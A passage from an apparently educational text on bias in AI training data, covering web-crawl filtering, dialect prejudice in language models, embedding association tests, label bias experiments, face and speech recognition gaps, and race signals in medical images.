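H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x),

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x, and the sum runs over all other sites. If 1,000 sites link directly to a newspaper, they add 1,000 to its score. If the same sites can reach a village newsletter only through a chain of three links, they add 333. Communities that few outsiders link to are therefore likely to be sparse in the archive.

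Developers then discard most of what the crawler found. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a reconstruction of one well-known set of filters kept 13% of the text. Some filters are simple rules about length, repetition or forbidden words. Others are classifiers that score how closely a page resembles writing the developer considers good.

OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3 compared web pages with Wikipedia, books and sites that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage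 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points.

The classifier's scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary awards, so "quality" here mostly means resemblance to the chosen examples. Wealthier schools may have better-edited newspapers, in which case the scores also partly reflect skill.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out whose writing the filters remove. One common set of rules removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Differences between regions were smaller, with 31% removed for eastern Asia and 26% for northern Europe. The researchers read a sample from heavily filtered topics and found product lists that had probably relied on pictures, so unequal removal does not always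 mean that a group's writing is lost.

For African American English, the loss is better documented. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 open training collections and found that documents in the dialect made up at most 0.18% of any of them. Thirteen of 16 automatic filters were more likely to remove such documents than documents in white mainstream English. By the study's counts, a list of forbidden words used to filter C4, a collection made from Common Crawl, removed 37% of the documents in the dialect, compared with about 8% of all documents.

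Three native speakers read a sample of the dialect texts left in C4 and judged that 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some of these came from companies that imitated the dialect on social media. The readers also judged that 24.5% of the sample reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another on this no more often than chance would predict.

Filtering continues after training in the many products that use a guardrail, a second model that blocks harmful prompts and answers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of those that mentioned transgender people and 44% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept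 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately over-represented cases on which the systems disagreed, so that percentage is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports experiments suggesting that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. This weakens the argument that developers need strict filters, despite their drawbacks, to build a capable model. Developers still have a separate reason to remove abuse.

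### The word-embedding association test

Before chatbots, researchers looked for prejudice in word embeddings, which represent each word by a single list of numbers, or vector. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan devised the best-known test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), and *Science* published the final version in 2017. They adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. For example, people pair pleasant words with flowers faster than with insects. The embedding version uses the closeness of two vectors instead of speed.

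The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as first names common among white and among Black Americans. It also needs two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant words ("love", "peace") and unpleasant ones ("filth", "murder"). The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. For each name w, the researchers calculated

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B).

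A name with a higher score is closer to the pleasant words relative to the unpleasant ones. They then compared the two sets of names with the effect size

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s across all the names),

which cannot exceed 2. Finally, they calculated how often a random division of the same names into two equal sets would produce as large a difference.

The researchers applied the test to GloVe, a widely used embedding trained on 840 billion words and word pieces from Common Crawl. White names were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of d = 1.41, a result that random divisions would produce less than once in 100 million times. In the original psychological experiment, 26 people had shown an effect size of 1.17 with a slightly longer list of names. The two effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the first reflects variation between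 words and the second reflects variation between people.

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes such tests for using short word lists and, in many cases, no neutral words for comparison. A single effect size can therefore make the method look more precise than it is.

### Judgements about speakers of a dialect

Researchers can also test how language models judge people. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) examined 12 versions of five models: OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the older research models RoBERTa and T5. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

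The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The sentences never mentioned race. The two texts in each pair had the same meaning, so any difference in the probabilities came from the dialect. Another set of tweets, without matching translations, gave similar results overall.

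The adjectives came from studies in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012 in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all linked the dialect most strongly with "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Across all the models, the associations were closest to the human answers from 1933 and less favorable than those in any of the four studies. The comparison is inexact because the people judged a named group, whereas the models judged speakers of a dialect. People, too, might judge the dialect more harshly than the named group.

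Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to decide imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence was one text by the defendant.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict the defendant of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Choose death over life in prison for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The models were also less likely to link speakers of the dialect with jobs in general. They linked them most weakly with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. These tasks are artificial, and the percentages cannot predict what a model would decide with a full case file or job application, but the results show that dialect alone can change the decision.

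Hofmann and colleagues tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a bias against any text that departs from standard English could not adequately explain the results. Each of eight grammatical or spelling features of African American English, such as leaving out "is", also triggered the stereotypes on its own.

The answers were very different when the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly. The table shows the five strongest associations in each case, based on the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).

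| Model | Trained on human feedback | African Americans, named | Speakers of African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | Yes | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

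Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less prejudice toward the named group, but they showed more prejudice toward speakers of the dialect.

### Age and gender in images, text and résumés

Stereotypes about age are easier to check than stereotypes about personality because people's ages are recorded. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube with the US census. Women appeared younger than men on all five platforms, although the census shows no systematic difference in age between working men and women.

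Human coders or software estimated many of the ages, which could have introduced another bias, but the age gap also appeared among celebrities with known birth dates. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in images from the film database IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Those figures may be accurate for celebrities, since the film industry prefers young actresses, but they are misleading when a person or a model applies them to other jobs.

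For text, the researchers measured how strongly GPT-2 Large associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", with gender and with age. Categories more strongly associated with "male" were also more strongly associated with "old", with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern. But in the census, the share of women in an occupation has no correlation with the median age of its workers. The test compares different categories, so it does not show whether a model associates women with younger ages than men in the same job.

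The résumé experiment addressed that question. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Half had women's names and half had men's, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. For the same occupations, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

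ChatGPT then scored these résumés, and about 5,000 others, from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, which could be reasonable if they had more experience. But each additional year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years the difference is roughly 1.2 points, which is small but could still change how similar candidates rank. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

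Online images can also spread the distortion to people. In another experiment, 459 Americans guessed the age of workers in an occupation. Those who had first searched for a picture of the occupation and chosen one of a woman guessed 1.75 years younger than a control group, while those who had chosen one of a man guessed 0.64 years older.

### How much comes from the text?

Pretraining text is enough to produce these associations. GloVe had no later training, and GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 penalized the dialect without training on human feedback. The result also held when Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated their tests on an embedding trained on Google News articles with a different method. The gender associations of occupations in the two embeddings had a correlation of 0.88.

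Training can also strengthen the associations in the text. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports pilot experiments in which simple counts of which words occur together gave much weaker associations than the embedding did. The paper cites a similar finding for images, where models showed more gender bias than their training datasets.

The most direct way to find the texts responsible is to remove some, retrain the model and repeat the measurement. If d fell from 1.4 to 0.9 after a researcher removed one website, that site would account for 0.5 of the effect, given the rest of the collection. The 2018 paper develops a similar method for tracing an embedding's bias to its sources. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025), researchers could trace the biases of early embeddings to the training text, but the size of today's models and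 datasets, and secrecy about their contents, make this harder.

The link between particular texts and dialect prejudice is still a hypothesis. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that parodies of African American English on the web contribute to the prejudice, and Deas and colleagues found imitations of the dialect in C4. Neither group trained a model on the same text with the imitations removed. If the hypothesis is right, adding more text in the dialect could make the prejudice worse when much of that text is imitation.

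### Does later training remove associations or hide them?

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 offer a rough comparison of a model before and after training on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0. For speakers of African American English, the change from −1.1 to −1.0 was not statistically significant.

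The gap widened because answers about the named group improved, while judgements about dialect did not change significantly. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface and leaves it intact underneath, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The two models may also have differed in ways other than human feedback. The researchers also offer a simpler explanation, that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

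Bai and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; final version 2025). GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard benchmarks but did show bias on a version of the Implicit Association Test that they had adapted for written prompts. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this measure correlates strongly with embedding-based ones and predicts models' decisions. It also describes other recent work in which training against explicit bias left implicit associations in place. Bai and colleagues caution that the borrowed psychological terms describe what a model produces and do not imply that it has a human-like unconscious.

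The models in these experiments are now old. Törnberg tested newer ones in early 2026 and found the same split. They rated speakers of the dialect as less hireable, but not people with Black names. If he is right that developers trained out the bias against names, later training can change the judgements models make as well as how politely they describe people.

Testers also find it hard to tell whether an association has been removed from a model or only hidden. A prompt that reveals the association shows that it is still there, but if no prompt reveals it, the testers may not have tried the right one.

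### When an association reflects real statistics

One reply to these findings is that models merely learn what the world is like. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the embedding research itself. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how strongly GloVe linked 50 occupations with women, and found that the strength of the link had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in US labor statistics.

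So the embedding ranked the occupations roughly in the right order, but a correlation cannot show that the differences are the right size. If the text exaggerated every occupation's distance from an even split by 50%, the correlation would be the same.

An accurate association is harmless when a question is about a whole population, such as what share of nurses are women. It can also help a model interpret an ambiguous sentence, provided that little depends on the guess and the model drops that guess once the text gives the person's sex.

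A program can do harm when it treats what is true of most people in a group as true of each one. If 90% of nurses are women and a translation program always picks the likelier pronoun, it will call every nurse "she" and be wrong about all the men. Relying on an accurate association can also do harm when better evidence is available. The share of women among engineers adds little to a file that already lists an applicant's qualifications, and that share may itself result from earlier exclusion, like the shortage of trained women in the town with the men-only college.

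Many of the associations in this section can't be defended as accurate. Census data contradict the age gap between working men and women, and no statistic could make one group's names more "pleasant" than another's. Such associations can still affect practical results. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. With GloVe's vectors, the same sentence would get a lower rating if an actor's name were typical of Black Americans instead of white Americans.

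## Which kind of data bias does the most harm?

Underrepresentation, label bias and proxies often occur in the same dataset, so it is hard to tell which of them made a model unfair. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) separated their effects by adding measured amounts of each bias to existing datasets and comparing the resulting models.

Five of their seven datasets are tables: Adult (incomes from the US census), Compas (reoffending by criminal defendants), Crime (violent crime rates in American communities), Folktables (employment) and German (credit risk). The other two, NIH and Fitzpatrick17k, contain chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. In each dataset the researchers designated one group as disadvantaged, such as women in Adult and African American defendants in Compas. They analysed Adult twice, once by gender and once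 by marital status.

### How the experiments worked

Ceccon and colleagues created underrepresentation by deleting between 0% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's training examples. They created label bias by changing a share f of that group's positive labels to negative. In the Adult dataset, for example, they relabelled some women who earned more than $50,000 as earning less. The share f is the disadvantaged group's α from the section on labels.

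The researchers measured the strength of proxies by the AUC of a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the other features, and called this score the sAUC. To weaken the proxies, they removed the feature most correlated with the attribute, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until it did no better than chance. To strengthen the proxies, they added a feature equal to the protected attribute plus random noise, with less noise making a stronger proxy.

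The researchers altered the training and tuning data but not the test data. They ran each experiment ten times. The table shows the average equal opportunity gap for logistic regression on the five tabular datasets and for neural networks on the images.

| Dataset and attribute | sAUC | No added bias | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
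| NIH, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
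| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing 80% of the group had no statistically significant effect on the gap in any of the eight rows, but flipping all its positive labels widened the gap significantly in six. In the Adult dataset, the original model identified 61% of high-earning men and 53% of high-earning women. Flipping all the women's positive labels reduced those figures to 60% and 5%.

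Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly for gender in Adult and in NIH, but narrowed it for marital status. The likely reason for the narrowing is that 45% of married people in Adult had high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people. A model trained without unmarried people applies the rule for married people to them, so it predicts high incomes for them more often. Some of those extra predictions are wrong, but the equal opportunity gap does not include those errors.

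Label bias did far more damage than underrepresentation on these datasets. But the amounts of the two biases were measured on scales with no common unit, and the experiment cannot show whether flipping 20% of labels is more or less common in practice than losing 80% of a group. The researchers also flipped labels at random, whereas a prejudiced manager may consistently reject a particular kind of applicant.

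### Why wrong labels need proxies

The gap grew most where proxies were strong. When every positive label was flipped, it rose by 0.27 to 0.47 in the four rows with an sAUC above 0.9, by just under 0.2 for Fitzpatrick17k and German, and hardly at all for Folktables and Compas.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain why with the law of total probability. If d is the disadvantaged group and a the other group, the share of positive labels among people with features x is

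P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x, d) P(d | x) + P(Y = 1 | x, a) P(a | x).

A model that does not receive the protected attribute can learn only the left-hand side. Suppose 80% of each group is truly positive, but half of the disadvantaged group's positive labels have been flipped, so only 40% of its members are labeled positive. The model accepts anyone whose predicted probability exceeds 50%.

| What the features reveal about group | Disadvantaged share of the data | Prediction for disadvantaged people | Prediction for others |
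|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Any | 40%, rejected | 80%, accepted |
| Nothing | 20% | 72%, accepted | 72%, accepted |
| Nothing | 80% | 48%, rejected | 48%, rejected |

The disadvantaged group bears all the damage when the data contain perfect proxies, but both groups share it when there are no proxies. In that case, if the mislabelled group is small, correct labels from the other group outweigh the errors. If it is large, the model fails both groups while the equal opportunity gap stays at zero.

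Something similar happened in Compas, where a positive label means that a defendant did not reoffend. Flipping the labels had no significant effect on the gap, but only because the model became much worse for both groups. The share of non-reoffenders it identified fell from 85% to 22% among white defendants and from 68% to 7% among African American defendants. Folktables has equally weak proxies, but its disadvantaged group makes up only 11% of the data. The equivalent shares fell much less there, from 83% to 75% in the advantaged group and from 79% to 66% in the disadvantaged group.

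Jones and colleagues tested the argument on 11 combinations of medical dataset and attribute, mislabelling 25% of one group's positive cases. Accuracy did not fall significantly in the five combinations where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy than the other group. However, all six combinations above 0.9 used chest X-rays and all five below it used photographs of skin or eyes, so other differences between the X-rays and photographs may have contributed.

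Jones and colleagues also checked how much information about each patient's group the trained networks had encoded. Networks trained on biased labels encoded more of this information when the images contained more of it. The researchers found no significant relationship between the two in networks trained on the original labels. This suggests that biased labels lead a model to use proxies for the group that it would otherwise make little use of.

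Ceccon and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by weakening the proxies within a single dataset, Adult. As they removed more features, the same amount of label flipping widened the gap between men and women less.

### Can adding people to a dataset hurt their group?

A common remedy for an unfair model is to collect more data from the disadvantaged group. Ceccon and colleagues tested what happens if some of the new labels are wrong. They compared models whose training data included the whole group with models whose training data left it out, first using the original labels and then with 20% of the group's positive labels flipped.

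With the original labels in the Adult dataset, leaving women out of the training data widened the gap by 0.13. With 20% flipped, leaving them out made almost no difference (−0.01). A model trained without women applies a rule learned from men, which fits women imperfectly. A model trained with the mislabelled women makes predictions for women that are too low. Here the two errors were about the same size.

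Ceccon and colleagues conclude that leaving a group out may be preferable even when label bias is fairly weak, but their evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that a moderate amount of label bias can cancel the benefit of including a group. Omission gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases, but the difference exceeded its standard deviation only for marital status, where omission had narrowed the gap even with the original labels.

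### The Data Bias Profile

Developers rarely have a clean test set, so Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that need only the dataset itself. Together, the measures form a Data Bias Profile, which could also go into the dataset's documentation.

The first measure, representation difference, is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. Men make up 68% of the Adult dataset, so the difference is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The measure for proxies is the sAUC.

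Separation difference, the measure for label bias, is more complicated. A developer trains a model to predict the labels and checks how well its scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The measure averages two differences:

- the probability that a positive advantaged person outranks a negative disadvantaged person, minus the probability that a positive disadvantaged person outranks a negative advantaged person;
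- the model's AUC within the advantaged group, minus its AUC within the disadvantaged group.

Suppose a model ranks a qualified man above an unqualified woman 95% of the time, but a qualified woman above an unqualified man only 75% of the time. If its AUC is 0.88 among men and 0.82 among women, the separation difference is the average of the two gaps, (0.20 + 0.06)/2 = 0.13. Random label flips raise this number because a mislabelled woman has the same kind of features as a correctly labelled one, so the model cannot separate them in its ranking.

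When the researchers added one bias at a time, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed fairly stable, except on Compas, where the separation difference barely responded to flipped labels. The profile also helped predict which repair would work. Adult's profile for marital status showed strong proxies, and removing the feature most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the model's unfairness. The same step had almost no effect on Folktables.

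Separation difference can miss prejudice that follows a consistent rule. In the hiring example at the start, the model with two cut-offs matched all six of the manager's decisions, so it ranked every hired applicant above every rejected one. All four probabilities in the formula equal 1, so the separation difference is zero.

The measure can also indicate bias where there is none. If men really are qualified more often, an accurate model may give them higher scores, which makes it easier for a qualified man to outrank an unqualified woman than for a qualified woman to outrank an unqualified man. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that correctly record a difference between groups. They also set no threshold for how much bias is too much, so for now the profile is useful mainly for comparing datasets.

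### When the labels used for checking are wrong too

Ceccon and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their test sets are random samples of the original data. Those data may already contain label bias. Compas probably does, because records of reoffending partly reflect police conduct. The researchers' figures therefore measure only the effect of the bias they added.

Outside an experiment, the same flaw usually affects all of a developer's labels. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined one consequence in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using about 192,000 mammograms. Their model classified breast tissue as denser or less dense. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly. For one manufacturer at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as less dense.

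The researchers then used a separate validation set to choose a cut-off at which the model wrongly flagged 10% of the less dense images. The table shows the share of dense images the model correctly flagged.

| Mislabelled manufacturer | Share of all images | All labels correct | Only training labels biased | Training and validation labels biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
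| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |

For Hologic, almost all the harm came from the validation labels. The relabelled images still looked dense and received high scores, so they counted as false alarms. The cut-off then had to rise to keep false alarms at 10%. Correct validation labels prevented most of this harm, but they helped Fujifilm much less because its few images hardly affected a cut-off chosen for all manufacturers together. Both the bias and the choice of groups were artificial, but the problem could arise wherever developers choose a cut-off from biased records.

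### Faces and voices

The finding that underrepresentation matters little conflicts with a widely held view. *Representation Matters* (2021), for example, calls representation in data "fundamental" to models that work for a whole population. Much of the concern about underrepresentation comes from face and speech analysis systems, which Ceccon and colleagues did not test.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an influential early study, found that commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs were more accurate for some groups than for others. It also found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, two standard collections for testing facial analysis. A program could do well on such collections and still fail often on people with darker skin. But these percentages describe test images, so they do not show that unbalanced training data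 caused the errors.

In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained face recognition models to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They first used about 300,000 images from each of four ethnic groups, then left one group out.

| Group left out | Accuracy on that group with all four in training | Accuracy with the group left out |
|---|---|---|
| African | 92.9% | 80.3% |
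| Asian | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| White | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Indian | 94.0% | 90.2% |

Leaving African faces out of the training set nearly tripled the error rate on them, from 7.1% to 19.8%. Accuracy on each of the other groups fell by less than one percentage point, so the smaller training set cannot explain the rise in errors on African faces. This is strong evidence that leaving a group out entirely does harm, but the researchers did not test smaller imbalances.

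Even with equal numbers from all four groups in the training data, the error rate for African faces was still 1.6 times that for white faces. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, suggest that balancing the data can improve a group's average scores without correcting the rare pairs of strangers that the model rates as unusually similar. These pairs matter because operators usually set face recognition systems to allow very few false matches.

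The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) cites a finding that commercial speech recognition systems made nearly twice as many errors for speakers of African American English as for white speakers. It attributes such gaps primarily to the composition of the training data.

In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) found no simple relationship between the gender mix of training data and how accurately a model recognises women's and men's speech. They further trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on 2,671 recordings, varying the share spoken by women from 0% to 100%. The original model got 11.7% of words wrong for women and 9.1% for men. After further training on men alone, the error rates were almost equal, at 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men.

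ElGhazaly and colleagues recommend training data with 60–70% women, but their results are too erratic to support a precise figure. The error rate for women was 9.1% with 60% women in training, 7.5% with 70% and 9.6% with 80%, and the test included only 33 speakers. Whisper had also been trained on other recordings before the experiment, so even the "0% women" version had probably been trained on many women's voices.

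### When a group's share matters

Studies of medical images also disagree. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) reached the conclusion in their title, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, but later studies found cases where adding images of women did not improve results for women. To explain such conflicts, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) argue in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents that group's examples differently from other examples with the same label.

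In their simplest test, a network had to sort pictures of red and green digits into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the network did about equally well on red digits whether or not its later training included any. But the task does require recognizing the digits, and the network did much worse on high digits when its later training included only low ones.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on the effect. Let ε be the largest difference between two groups, among examples with the same label, in the probability that the model's representation falls in any given region. If a developer changes only the groups' shares and retrains only the network's last layer, then for each group

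change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

where both changes are absolute values. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, no group's accuracy can change by more than five points.

In tests on X-rays, skin images and online comments, a group's share of the data mattered more when its representations were more distinct. For two large radiology models, balancing the data by type of image, such as the angle of the X-ray, raised average accuracy across the groups by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Most of the effects were modest, and the method does not identify the best shares.

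This explanation fits the results from X-rays and faces. A chest X-ray reveals a patient's sex almost perfectly, but a model trained on correct labels may not need that information to recognize disease. Face recognition depends on the details that distinguish one person from another, which may differ between groups. Most of Huber and colleagues' models relied more on coarse patterns for African faces than for other faces, and more on fine patterns for Asian faces. Alloula and colleagues did not test face recognition, so it is still a conjecture that the explanation applies there.

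Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing. That is reasonable for datasets like Adult, where a model trained on a fifth of the women's records did about as well as one trained on all of them. In face recognition, it would be a mistake if it meant leaving a group out of training altogether. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion, and Alloula and colleagues give a similar warning about theirs.

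## Why is it hard to check a large dataset for bias?

Ceccon and colleagues knew which biases their datasets contained because they had added them, but a developer who receives a finished dataset has to find out which biases it contains. A dataset audit is a systematic check for properties likely to make a model treat groups differently. Auditors face several obstacles, and they cannot overcome the first just by reading the data carefully.

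### Signals that people cannot see

Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray does not show a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by training neural networks on three collections of chest X-rays, each from more than 50,000 patients, with patients' self-reported race as the label. The main models identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other two. Models for chest CT scans and mammograms also did well. Radiologists who attempt the task do no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

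Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations for how the model predicts race. An explanation fails if the factor it names predicts race poorly by itself, or if the model still predicts race well without that factor.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
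| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | Predict race from these alone | 0.65 |

The signal was also spread across the image. In most cases, a model given only a ninth of an X-ray predicted race almost as well as one given the whole image. Models did better than chance even on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists among them could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the model could still predict race.

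These tests show that no single factor on the list accounts for the result, but they do not rule out a combination of many weak clues. Such a combination can reveal a group almost perfectly, as the example with 101 features showed, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that it could be partly responsible. One of their results suggests this, since the AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained a model on data in which diseases were equally common across races.

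### What the models may be detecting

Later researchers have traced part of the signal to how hospitals take and process images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews this work, including a study which found that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, contribute a great deal. Another study, *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023), found that a model could identify race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their positions. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of white and Asian patients, also attributes the predictions largely to non-biological factors.

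The mix of patients in a dataset can also affect how well a network appears to predict race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted race only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital. The researchers then changed the training data so that men made up a larger share of the white patients than of the others. When men made up the same share of both groups, the AUC was 0.57. As the imbalance approached 100%, the AUC rose to about 0.85, roughly the networks' AUC for predicting sex, because they were largely using sex to predict race.

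*An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that models used mainly the areas outside the heart in heart MRI scans, and that cropping the scans tightly around the heart reduced the models' accuracy almost to chance. The cause therefore seems to differ between types of image, and nobody has fully explained the result for chest X-rays.

A model that can be trained to detect race may not use race when it diagnoses disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose chest conditions, then measured how well a classifier could read race from the networks' internal representations. The AUC was 0.64, far below the 0.98 of networks trained to detect race. They had taken several precautions against bias, and the figure might be higher without them. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital and hardly affected diagnosis. Sutariya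 and Petersen also cite work in which racial gaps in diagnosis tended to disappear after researchers adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments do not establish this, and they report finding no new disparities in performance. Their result does show that auditors cannot rule out a proxy for race by looking at the images. Auditors have to train a classifier to search for it, which requires a record of each patient's race. The same is true of numerical data. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

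### Thousands of subgroups

Even with complete records, an auditor has to decide which groups to compare. A model may perform acceptably on average for women and for Black patients but poorly for Black women. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in several disadvantaged groups, including Black women, and that its gaps between groups were larger than radiologists' gaps.

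The number of possible groups grows very quickly. Suppose a dataset records ten yes-or-no attributes. To define a subgroup, an auditor can require "yes", require "no" or ignore the attribute, which gives three options for each of the ten. One of the resulting combinations ignores every attribute and so describes the whole dataset. The number of subgroups is therefore

3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048.

Each comparison also needs enough people. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups whose rates are both close to 50%. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(0.5/n). By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that test, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger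 still, or 2.80 in total. Setting 2.80 × √(0.5/n) equal to 0.05 gives

n = 0.5 × (2.80/0.05)² ≈ 1,570 people in each group.

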